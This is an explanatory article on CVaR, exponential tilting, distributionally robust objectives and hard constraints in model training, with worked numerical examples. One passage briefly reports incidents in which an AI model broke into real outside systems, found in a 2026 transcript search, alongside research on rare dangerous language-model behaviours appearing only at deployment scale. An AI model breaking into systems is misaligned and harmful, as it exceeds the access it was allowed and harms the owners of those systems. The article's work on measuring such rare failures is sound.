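# Distributionally Robust Optimisation and Conditional Value-at-Risk Objectives as Alternatives to Hard Constraints in Training

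## Average loss, tail loss and hard constraints

Machine-learning engineers usually train a model by adjusting its parameters to minimise its average error over a set of examples. A model with a low average error can still do very badly on a few examples. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR, the average of the worst losses), exponential tilting (weighting losses by their exponential) and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO, minimising loss under the worst nearby distribution) change the training objective so that the largest errors count for more, but training still minimises a single number. A hard constraint instead sets a limit, and a model that breaks it is unacceptable however well it performs otherwise.

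The choice matters most where one bad outcome can outweigh many good ones. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (Soma and Yoshida, 2020) gives the examples of a patient's death, a bankruptcy and a wrecked robot. A bankruptcy leaves no later rounds in which gains could offset the loss.

### Loss and empirical risk minimisation

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example. For a classifier, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, 1.0 if it was 37%, and 3.0 if it was 5%.

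The standard account of what to do with these numbers dates from 1991. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, describes inputs x that arrive from a fixed but unknown distribution, a supervisor who attaches an answer y to each, and a learning machine that offers a set of functions f(x, w), one for each setting w of its parameters. The quantity worth minimising is the risk, meaning the expected loss over everything the distribution P can produce:

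$$R(w) = \int L(y, f(x,w))\, dP(x,y)$$

Nobody knows P. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) therefore replaces the risk with the average loss on the n training examples,

$$E(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i,w))$$

and assumes that the w with the lowest E(w) also has a risk close to the lowest possible. Vapnik gives the condition for this to work: as n grows, the training average must approach the true risk for all the functions in the set at once. Where the condition holds, the guarantee is real, but it is a guarantee about an average. Classical learning theory, as Soma and Yoshida remark, does not control rare disasters.

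ERM's practical advantages largely explain its wide use in deep learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, point out that the gradient on one randomly drawn example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss, so training can work through a huge data set a few examples at a time. The gradient of the largest loss can't be estimated this way, because most random draws miss the example that determines it. They also dispute, for data that mixes typical and rare cases, the common argument that fitting the training set very closely is wasted effort because sampling noise swamps the extra accuracy. With such data, under certain conditions, getting even a few rare training examples right is enough for good accuracy on unseen rare ones.

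### Three models and ten losses

Suppose an engineer tests three models on the same ten examples and lists each model's losses in increasing order.

| Model | Losses | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 3.0 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.7 (eight times), 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.65 (nine times), 1.2 | 0.705 | 1.2 |

ERM selects A because it has the lowest mean loss, even though a single loss of 3.0 makes up half of its total. A's loss is 0.5 or less on eight of the ten examples, while B's and C's losses are above 0.5 on all ten. If these are cross-entropies, A gave the right answer a probability of only 5% on its worst example, while B gave it at least about 37% on every example.

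A model's losses, taken together, form a distribution, and the largest ones form its tail. Value-at-risk (VaR) marks where the tail begins. Choose a worst fraction α, say 0.2. The VaR is then the smallest threshold τ such that at least a share 1 − α of the losses lie at or below it:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = \inf\{\tau : \Pr(\text{loss} \le \tau) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

(Some papers use α for the rest of the distribution, so their α = 0.95 is α = 0.05 here.) With α = 0.2, eight of the ten losses must be at or below the threshold, so the VaR is 0.5 for A, 0.65 for C and 0.7 for B, and A is again the best. The drawback of VaR is that it depends on where the tail starts but not on how far it extends. If A's loss of 3.0 were 300, its VaR would still be 0.5, but its mean would rise to 30.3. With α = 0.1, A and B have the same VaR, 0.9, although A's one loss above that value is three times B's.

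### Rare failures behind a good average

A low average puts only a weak limit on any single loss. If no loss is negative, none can exceed the mean times the number of examples. That bound is 6.0 for A, but 600,000 for a million examples with the same mean. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) write in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* that people who train to minimise average loss accept occasional large losses on difficult examples to do well on average.

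Waymo's driverless taxis are an example from deployment. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the company counts 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from driving themselves on the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from these incidents. They happened after the period the record covers, but they would not have changed it because it counts only crashes.

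KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a DMV spokesperson, who called the freeway service an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and fixes. The new restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, so an even better crash record on city streets would presumably not lift it. Part of the problem here is the choice of what to count, rather than the use of an average. But the average number of work-zone incursions per mile would probably have looked tiny too, and the regulator would have made the same objection.

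Rare failures matter for language models because the models are used so heavily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A failure that occurs on one request in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 requests, but it will occur about a thousand times in a billion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts in 2026 and found four incidents in which a model had broken into real outside systems, with no others of similar severity. Better simulation of ordinary use helps only up to a point. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method for estimating how common a behaviour will be in deployment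 loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Changing the number or setting a limit

An engineer who is unhappy with the choice of A can still minimise a number, but one that gives large losses more weight. CVaR, tilting and DRO are all ways to do this. Each gives every model a score, so any two models can be compared and there is always a best score to aim for.

The alternative is to state what is acceptable. A hard constraint is a limit that a model must meet whatever its other merits, and the numerical value of the limit, written c, is the constraint level. With a limit on the loss ℓ of every single example, and the average still as the goal, the training problem becomes

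$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_i(w)\le c\ \text{ for every } i$$

A model is feasible if it meets every constraint, and a problem is infeasible if no model can meet all of its constraints. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) call solutions that violate a constraint "inadmissible, regardless of their objective value", although they concede that practitioners often tolerate small numerical violations. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) states that a classifier that misses its fairness requirement serves no practical purpose, however accurate it is.

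In the example, only B is feasible at c = 1.0, so B is selected despite having the highest mean loss of the three. At c = 1.2 both B and C are feasible, and C is selected for its lower mean. At c = 3.0 every model is feasible and A is selected, as under ERM. At c = 0.8 the problem is infeasible, because even B has losses of 0.9 and 1.0. Ranking the models by a score would still select one, but under this limit the engineer has no acceptable model and must find a better one, correct the data or raise the limit.

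Choosing c is therefore difficult. In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) train networks only to keep each training example's loss within a limit. They attribute infeasibility to models with too little capacity and to noisy or mislabelled data, and they warn that a loose limit may not ensure good performance. Their formulation treats all models that meet the limit as equally good, so at c = 1.2 it would give no reason to prefer C to B.

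In return, the engineer gets a statement that others can check. "No loss above 1.0" is true of B on these ten examples and false of A. The *Position* paper emphasises that people can report and contest a stated level, and that anyone who relaxes it has visibly changed the problem.

But a hard constraint can apply to the mean instead of the tail. If the engineer capped the mean at 0.7, only A would pass, despite its loss of 3.0. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Everywhere Learning* that constraints that hold only on average guarantee nothing about how often individual violations occur or how large they are. They instead limit the loss at each data point, as in the formula above.

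The term also has a looser use in AI. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic uses "hard constraints" to mean rules, stated in words, about high-stakes behaviours the model should never engage in. In optimisation, a hard constraint is a numerical limit on a quantity that a training procedure or a test can compute.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Researchers use "worst case" to mean at least three different things, and a good result on one may be no evidence about the others.

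**The worst training example** is the one with the largest loss in the data at hand. That loss is 3.0 for A, 1.2 for C and 1.0 for B. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler study training that minimises this maximum instead of the mean. The maximum is never smaller than the mean, so keeping the maximum below some value is a stronger guarantee than keeping the mean below it. However, a single outlier can make the result meaningless. If the example where A scored 3.0 is mislabelled, then A was right to give that label a low probability, and rejecting A because of that loss would be a mistake.

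Loss on **the worst group or shifted distribution** is also an average, taken over one part of the population or over a population whose mix differs from the training data. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes this measure for certifying models before they are used in new conditions. Suppose the last two losses in each list come from one hospital and the other eight from another. The worse hospital's average is then 1.95 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.925 for C. C is the best model by this measure, although B has the smallest maximum loss. A group average can hide a bad individual case, as the overall average can.

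**The worst input that could ever occur** may be one that nobody has collected. B's largest loss on ten examples is 1.0, but its loss on an eleventh could be anything. Some research considers only small adversarial changes, which are slight alterations made to an input deliberately to cause an error. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) stresses that resistance to these changes is distinct from robustness to larger shifts in the data. Boero and colleagues set a broader requirement, that the limit hold with probability one over the data distribution. From a finite sample, they seek a weaker guarantee that, given enough data, the trained model will with high probability meet the limit on all but a small fraction of inputs. A small fraction of a billion requests can still be many failures, and the guarantee does not cover inputs from outside the distribution. An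 assessor may therefore have to estimate how severe the worst failures in deployment will be without having observed any of them, a problem that *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) addresses.

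## Conditional value-at-risk: minimising the average of the worst losses

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the losses in the tail, so unlike value-at-risk (VaR) it reflects how large they are. With ten examples and a worst fraction α of 0.2, it is the average of the two largest losses, which is 1.95 for model A (from 0.9 and 3.0), 0.95 for B (0.9 and 1.0) and 0.925 for C (0.65 and 1.2). An engineer who minimises CVaR at this α therefore chooses C, whereas one who uses ERM chooses A.

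The definition is simple but awkward to use in training. To find the worst fifth of a million examples, a program has to compute a million losses and sort them, and every parameter update can change the order.

### One extra variable instead of sorting

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round the sorting while working on financial portfolios. For n losses, their formula is

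$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\eta)_+\right\}$$

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The new variable η is a trial threshold. (The paper itself uses α for the threshold and β for 1 minus the worst fraction.)

Raising η slightly while holding the model fixed shows why the formula works. The first term grows by the amount η rises. If a share s of the losses lies above η, the second term shrinks by s/α times as much. The total therefore falls while s is larger than α and rises once s is smaller. It is lowest when exactly the worst fraction α of losses lies above η, which is the definition of the VaR threshold. At that point the second term is the average amount by which the worst losses exceed η, so adding η gives their average.

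For model A with α = 0.2, αn is 2. At η = 0.5, two losses exceed the threshold, by 0.4 and 2.5, and the formula gives 0.5 + 2.9/2 = 1.95. At η = 0.9, only the loss of 3.0 exceeds it, by 2.1, and the formula gives 0.9 + 2.1/2 = 1.95. Every threshold between these two gives the same value, because exactly αn = 2 losses lie above it. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the best thresholds always form an interval, often a single point, with the VaR at its left end. A threshold outside the interval gives too high a value, such as 2.1 at η = 0.3 or 2.25 at η = 1.5, so a badly chosen η can make a model look worse than it is but never better.

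The formula is useful for training because it is an average of separate terms, one per example. Minimising it over the model's parameters and η together gives the same model as minimising CVaR directly, so the problem becomes ERM with a modified loss and one more parameter. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting algorithm, which draws one example at random at each step. If the example's loss is above η, the algorithm updates the model on it and raises η a little; otherwise it lowers η and the example contributes nothing to the model's update. With α = 0.2, each upward move of η is four times the size of a downward one (0.8 against 0.2, times the step size), so η settles where one example in five has a loss above it.

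Many papers define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above the VaR. This is correct for a continuous distribution, which Rockafellar and Uryasev assume, but it can be badly wrong for a finite list of losses. B's VaR at α = 0.2 is 0.7, and all ten of its losses are at or above 0.7, so this definition gives B's mean, 0.75, while the formula gives the correct 0.95. The formula also handles fractions that don't correspond to a whole number of examples. At α = 0.25 the tail of A contains two and a half examples, so the loss of 0.5 counts half, and CVaR is (3.0 + 0.9 + 0.25)/2.5 = 1.66. The Fields Institute's *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting the "atom" of probability at the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the discrete case in a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

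### An adversary with a limit on each weight

CVaR can also be written as a contest. Imagine an adversary who wants the model to look as bad as possible and may choose how much each example counts. The weights must add up to 1, and no example may get more than 1/(αn):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i=1$$

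In the example, the limit is 0.5. The adversary's best move against A is to put a weight of 0.5 on each of the losses 3.0 and 0.9, which gives a weighted average of 1.95.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give this form and the threshold formula side by side, and call their equality a standard duality relationship. A short argument shows why they agree. For any permitted weights q and any threshold η,

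$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\eta+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)\ \le\ \eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+$$

The equality holds because the weights add up to 1. The inequality holds because replacing negative differences with zero, and every weight with its maximum, cannot decrease the sum. So the value from any reweighting is at most the value from any threshold. The two are equal when η is the VaR and the adversary puts the maximum weight on every loss above it and the remaining weight on losses equal to it.

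The average loss on any subset that contains at least a fraction α of the examples can't exceed CVaR, because the adversary is allowed to weight the subset's members equally. For model C, this means that no group of two or more of the ten examples has an average loss above 0.925. The hospital in the previous section that supplied two of the ten examples is one such group, and its averages equal the CVaRs because it happened to contain each model's two worst cases. An engineer who uses CVaR doesn't need to know which examples came from which hospital.

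Curi and colleagues therefore interpret CVaR as protection against a change in the data that makes any part of it up to 1/α times as common. This makes CVaR a case of distributionally robust optimisation in which this limit on the weights defines the set of distributions.

### The gradient and the ignored examples

The gradient of CVaR is a weighted sum of the gradients on the individual examples, with the weights chosen by the adversary. For A at α = 0.2, the examples with losses 3.0 and 0.9 each get a weight of 0.5 and the other eight get zero, whereas ERM would give all ten a weight of 0.1. In general, only the worst fraction α of the examples contributes, each with 1/α times its ERM weight, which makes estimates from small batches noisy. If several examples tie at the threshold, the leftover weight can go to any of them, and each way of sharing it gives a valid direction (a subgradient).

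Changes in losses that stay below the threshold don't affect CVaR. If an engineer improved C so that eight of its losses fell from 0.65 to 0.05, the mean would drop from 0.705 to 0.225, but CVaR at α = 0.2 would stay at 0.925. Training on CVaR alone therefore gives no incentive to keep losses on easy examples low, as long as they stay out of the tail.

But CVaR can give a mislabelled example a lot of influence. If the label behind A's loss of 3.0 is wrong, the error gets a tenth of the total weight under ERM and half under CVaR.

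### Choosing the worst fraction

At α = 1 the limit on each weight is 1/n, the adversary has no freedom, and CVaR is the mean. Once α is 1/n or less, the adversary can put all the weight on one example, and CVaR is the maximum loss. Intermediate values of α change which model is best:

| α | A | B | C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.705 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.76 | C |
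| 0.2 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 0.925 | C |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |

A is best when α is above about 0.81, C when it is between 0.18 and 0.81, and B when it is below 0.18. The choice of C at α = 0.2 is therefore fragile, since an engineer who picked 0.15 would have chosen B. The engineer cannot determine the right α from the data. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, point out that minimising the average already involves an implicit value judgement about typical mistakes and rare, egregious ones. With CVaR, the engineer at least has to make that judgement explicit by choosing a value for α.

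Label noise limits how small α can be, at least in classification. Fan and colleagues call a loss calibrated if minimising the average of the worst losses still leads, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, to the most accurate decision for every input. Some errors are unavoidable because the same input sometimes comes with different labels, and the rate of these errors is called the Bayes error. For common losses, calibration fails if α is below the Bayes error. For the hinge loss, which penalises predictions that are wrong or only narrowly right, an α above twice the Bayes error is enough for calibration. With the hinge loss and 5% unavoidable errors, α = 0.03 is too small and α = 0.12 is large enough, but the theorem does not settle α = 0.07. Intuitively, a very small tail may contain little except unavoidable errors, and training then fits the model to them. The maximum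 loss is the extreme case, because its α of 1/n falls below any fixed rate of noise as the data set grows.

### Why CVaR is convex and VaR is not

A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never goes below the graph between those points. Convex functions are easier to minimise because any local minimum is also a global one.

A case with three examples shows how VaR and CVaR differ. Suppose one setting of the parameters gives losses of 3, 0 and 0, another gives 0, 3 and 0, and the setting halfway between gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Take α = 1/3, so that the tail is one example. VaR is 0 at both ends but 1.5 in the middle, so it is not convex. CVaR is 3 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle. Minimising VaR would push the model towards concentrating all the loss on one example, where it does not affect VaR.

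If the losses are convex in the parameters, CVaR is convex too. Each of the adversary's permitted reweightings gives a sum of losses with non-negative weights, which is convex, and CVaR is the maximum of these sums, which is also convex. This argument does not apply to VaR. Fan and colleagues write the k-th largest loss as a difference of two convex functions: k times the average of the k largest losses, minus k − 1 times the average of the k − 1 largest. For the second-largest loss of A, that is 2 × 1.95 − 3.0 = 0.9. A difference of convex functions need not be convex, and Rockafellar and Uryasev cite earlier work in which VaR had several local minima as portfolio positions changed.

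Convexity has less practical value for neural networks. Their losses aren't convex in the parameters, so the CVaR of those losses isn't either. The only remaining benefit is that CVaR adds no non-convexity of its own.

### Coherence

Financial researchers had a separate complaint about VaR. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and used "coherent" for measures with all four. Stated for losses, they are:

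- **Monotonicity:** if one loss is at least as large as another in every case, its risk is at least as large.
- **Translation:** adding a constant to the loss in every case adds the same constant to the risk.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two losses added together is no larger than the sum of their separate risks.

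VaR has the first three properties but can violate subadditivity. Lecture notes from Lehigh University give the example of two bonds that cost $100 each and independently have a 4% chance of defaulting. At α = 0.05, each bond's VaR is zero, because it has a 96% chance of losing nothing. But the chance that neither defaults is 0.96², or about 92%, which is below 95%, so the VaR of the pair is $100, more than the sum of the individual VaRs.

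CVaR gives a more sensible answer. The worst 5% of cases for one bond consists of the 4% in which it loses $100 and a further 1% in which it loses nothing, for an average of $80. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% in which both bonds default and lose $200 and a further 4.84% in which one defaults and loses $100. The average is $103.20, well below the $160 that subadditivity allows. CVaR is always subadditive because the adversary must use one set of weights for the combined loss, and those weights can't give either part a higher average loss than the weights chosen for that part alone.

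Some critics in banking object to subadditivity because a merger can expose a healthy business to the failure of a weak one. That objection seems to concern mergers that change the losses, whereas the axiom compares losses that stay fixed. Similarly, a bound on the total loss of two software components may not hold if connecting them creates new failures.

### From portfolios to classifiers

Rockafellar and Uryasev tested their formula on a portfolio of Japanese shares and options, using 1,000 simulated one-day outcomes. When they adjusted one position to minimise CVaR, the portfolio had a 95% probability of gaining at least 205,927, so it looked safe by VaR, but it lost 1,183,040 on average in the remaining 5% of cases. Adjusting four positions together reduced CVaR to 37,335, from 2,022,060 for the original portfolio. The calculation took four to eight minutes on a 450 MHz computer.

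They also found that minimising CVaR, VaR or the variance selects the same portfolio if every portfolio's loss is normally distributed, the required return fixes the mean, and the tail is no more than half of the distribution. CVaR leads to different choices when some tails are longer than the spread of ordinary losses would suggest, as A's is.

Machine learning had arrived at the same objective by another route. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on either side. In 2000, Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues, in *New Support Vector Algorithms*, introduced a version called the ν-SVM, in which a parameter ν controls the number of support vectors, the examples that determine where the boundary lies. Write mᵢ for example i's margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. Apart from a penalty on large parameters,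 the ν-SVM minimises

$$-\nu\rho+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\rho-m_i)_+$$

over the classifier and a non-negative number ρ. Now call −mᵢ the loss and −ρ the threshold η. The expression becomes ν times the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with ν in the place of α. The support vectors are the examples to which the adversary gives weight, which is why, as Takeda and Sugiyama, in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, note, ν roughly specifies the fraction of examples that become support vectors.

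In *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score*, Gotoh and Takeda (2004) built a classifier by applying CVaR to the distances between the data points and the decision boundary, and proved that it matches the ν-SVM under some parameter settings.

In 2017, Fan and colleagues proposed the "average top-k loss", the mean of the k largest losses, which is identical to CVaR when k = αn. Curi and colleagues observe that Fan and colleagues did not mention this relationship. They proposed the loss because the mean and the maximum fail in opposite ways. On synthetic data sets of 200 points, a linear classifier trained on the mean loss misclassified small clusters of examples, while one trained on the maximum loss went wrong because of a few outliers. Training on the average of the ten largest losses (α = 0.05) gave a boundary closer to the best possible linear one than either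 of these did.

The terms "top-k loss" and "average top-k loss" are easy to confuse. The top-k loss is only the k-th largest loss, so it is a form of VaR and, like VaR, is not convex. *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that researchers widely use the average top-k loss as a convex replacement. The survey also covers top-k losses that rank the possible labels for one example instead of ranking the examples.

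The worst fraction can also consist of whole classes. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) trained image classifiers to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs and tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With standard training, the classifiers got 51.4% of the altered images right on average, but only 23.5% in the worst class. Applying CVaR to the classes raised worst-class accuracy to just 24.4% and average accuracy to 51.7%. Their own method, which learns to draw more examples from the hardest classes, reached 32.0% in the worst class and 50.1% on average. So a tail objective can have little effect on the tail in practice, and the result may depend heavily on the method used to optimise it.

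### Spectral risk measures

An engineer who dislikes ignoring everything below the threshold can mix CVaRs at several values of α. The result is a spectral risk measure:

$$\sum_j \lambda_j\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_j},\qquad \lambda_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\lambda_j=1$$

or an integral in place of the sum if the mixture is continuous. Because CVaR at α = 1 is the mean, a simple case is half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.2. On ten examples this gives each of the eight smallest losses a weight of 0.05 and each of the two largest a weight of 0.30. The scores are 1.275 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.815 for C. If eight of C's losses fell to 0.05, its score would now improve, to 0.575.

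Each member of the family can also be written as a weighted average of the sorted losses, with weights that add up to 1 and never decrease as the losses get larger. Any such average is a mixture of CVaRs, and every mixture of CVaRs can be written this way. VaR isn't in the family because it puts all the weight on one rank and none on the larger losses.

Other tail objectives can be built from mixtures of CVaR at different levels. Under mild technical conditions, any coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses equals the largest value over a set of such mixtures. This result is called the Kusuoka representation, and Levy and colleagues use it to extend an error bound they prove for CVaR to other robust objectives.

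## Exponential tilting: weighting losses by their exponential

CVaR divides the examples sharply, because those above the threshold share all the weight and those below it get none. Exponential tilting uses weights that rise smoothly with the loss, so every example keeps some influence. For n losses and a chosen number t, the tilt, the objective is

$$R_t=\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{e^{t\ell_1}+e^{t\ell_2}+\cdots+e^{t\ell_n}}{n}$$

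The exponential magnifies large losses far more than small ones. The logarithm and the division by t then bring the result back to the scale of the losses, so if every loss is 0.7, the tilted loss is 0.7 for any t.

The formula is much older than its use in machine learning. In finance it is called the entropic risk measure, and optimisation researchers were using it as a smooth substitute for the maximum by 1972. Li, Beirami and colleagues proposed it as a general alternative to ERM in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), and their later paper *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2023) extended the theory and experiments.

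### Weights from the gradient

The chain rule shows how much each example counts. Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum of exponentials in the denominator, and differentiating each exponential produces a factor t that cancels the 1/t in front:

$$\nabla R_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,\nabla\ell_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{t\ell_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\ell_j}}$$

The gradient is therefore a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(t × loss). If one example's loss is higher than another's by 1, it gets 2.7 times the weight at t = 1 and 148 times the weight at t = 5. For the three models of the running example:

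| t | A | B | C | Best model | Weight of A's loss of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.341 | 0.741 | 0.685 | A | 0.05% |
| 0 (the mean) | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.705 | A | 10% |
| 1 | 1.195 | 0.756 | 0.721 | C | 61% |
| 5 | 2.54 | 0.784 | 0.830 | B | over 99.99% |
| ∞ (the maximum) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | B | 100% |

A is best when t is below about 0.27, C when t is between 0.27 and 3.1, and B when t is above 3.1. As α shrinks, CVaR also selects A, then C, then B.

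Unlike CVaR, the tilted loss always falls when easy examples improve. If eight of C's losses fell from 0.65 to 0.05, its tilted loss at t = 1 would drop from 0.721 to 0.311, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 would not change. But a tilted weight can come arbitrarily close to 1, while CVaR caps the weight of each example. If the label behind A's loss of 3.0 is wrong, training at t = 5 consists almost entirely of fitting that error.

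The tilt also depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying every loss by five has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying t by five, so t = 1 would then select B instead of C. CVaR's ranking would stay the same. Entropic risk lacks positive homogeneity, so it isn't coherent in the sense of the previous section. An engineer who knows which t works for cross-entropy can infer little about which t to use for squared error.

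### From the mean to the maximum

As t grows, the largest exponential dominates the sum. The average of the n exponentials is at most exp(t × max) and at least exp(t × max)/n, because the largest one alone contributes that much. Taking logarithms and dividing by a positive t gives

$$\max_i \ell_i-\frac{\log n}{t}\ \le\ R_t\ \le\ \max_i \ell_i$$

For A at t = 5, the lower bound is 3.0 − 0.46 = 2.54, which equals the tilted loss to two decimal places. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so t must be about 138 to guarantee that the tilted loss is within 0.1 of the maximum. When t is negative, the smallest losses get the most weight, and the tilted loss approaches the minimum as t goes to minus infinity.

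For linear and logistic regression and related models, Li and colleagues proved that raising a positive t never increases the trained model's largest loss and never decreases its mean loss. In the running example, the largest loss also falls and the mean rises as the choice moves from A to C to B.

### Small tilts and the variance

Near t = 0, tilting penalises the variance of the losses. Write m for the mean loss and s for the mean squared loss. Expanding the exponential to second order gives

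$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{t\ell_i}\approx 1+tm+\frac{t^2}{2}s$$

Since log(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2, the logarithm of this is about tm + (t²/2)(s − m²). The quantity s − m² is the variance, so dividing by t leaves

$$R_t\approx m+\frac{t}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$$

A has a variance of 0.69. At t = 0.1 the approximation gives 0.635, and the true value is 0.637. At t = 1 it gives 0.945, well below the true value of 1.195, because it omits the higher-order terms, which measure how lopsided the losses are. For normally distributed losses those terms are zero, so the formula is exact at every t. *Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk* (2025) uses this to check its estimates of entropic risk.

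Minimising the approximation itself would be a mistake at large t. Its gradient weights each example in proportion to 1 + t(ℓ − m), which is negative when a loss is more than 1/t below the mean. For A at t = 5, the six examples with losses of 0.3 or less would get negative weights, so training would push their losses up. Exponential tilting avoids this because its weights are always positive.

### An adversary who pays for changing the weights

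CVaR is a contest with an adversary who may reweight the examples up to a limit. Tilting is a contest with an adversary who has no limit but pays a price. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the weights q are from equal weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q)=\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)$$

It is zero when all weights are 1/n and reaches log n when one example has all the weight. For t > 0,

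$$R_t=\max_q\left\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(q)\right\}$$

where the weights q are non-negative and add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula for the tilted weights as ℓᵢ = R_t + (1/t) log(npᵢ). Putting this into the braces turns them into

$$R_t-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The last sum is the KL divergence of q from p, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. So no reweighting can give the adversary more than R_t, and the tilted weights give exactly that. Against A at t = 1, they raise the average loss from 0.60 to 1.98 and incur a penalty of 0.785, which leaves 1.195. A larger t lowers the penalty for any given reweighting. With a negative t, the maximum becomes a minimum and the penalty is added, so the adversary becomes a helper that moves weight towards the small losses.

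Penalising KL distance is different from capping it, because under a penalty the distance the adversary moves depends on the model. At t = 1 that distance is 0.785 against A but only 0.018 against C, where there is less to gain. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025), which applies the tilted loss to a method for training generative models, describes minimising that loss as equivalent to minimising the worst-case loss over all reweightings within a KL bound. That holds only if the bound may depend on t and on the model.

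### The Chernoff bound and entropic value-at-risk

A low tilted loss also limits how common large losses can be. For any threshold γ and any t > 0, every loss of at least γ contributes at least exp(tγ) to the sum of exponentials. The share of such losses therefore satisfies

$$\Pr(\ell\ge\gamma)\ \le\ e^{-t\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{t\ell_i}=e^{-t(\gamma-R_t)}$$

This is the Chernoff bound, and its tightness depends on t. One of C's ten losses reaches 1.2, a share of 10%. The bound on that share is 62% at t = 1 and 16% at t = 5.

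The bound also works in reverse. Fix the share at α, solve for γ, and choose the t that gives the lowest threshold. The result is entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in *Entropic Value‐at‐Risk* (2012):

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha=\min_{t>0}\left\{R_t+\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right\}$$

By the same duality, EVaR is the highest average loss that an adversary can reach with a fixed KL budget of log(1/α). This explains the ordering

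$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha$$

The first inequality holds because CVaR averages losses that are at or above the VaR. For the second, recall that CVaR's adversary may give no example more than 1/(αn). Each log(nqᵢ) is then at most log(1/α), and so is their weighted average, the KL divergence. Every reweighting that CVaR allows is therefore within EVaR's budget, and EVaR allows others as well. At α = 0.2:

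| Model | VaR | CVaR | EVaR | Value of t that gives the EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.95 | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 17 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.925 | 1.13 | 7.4 |

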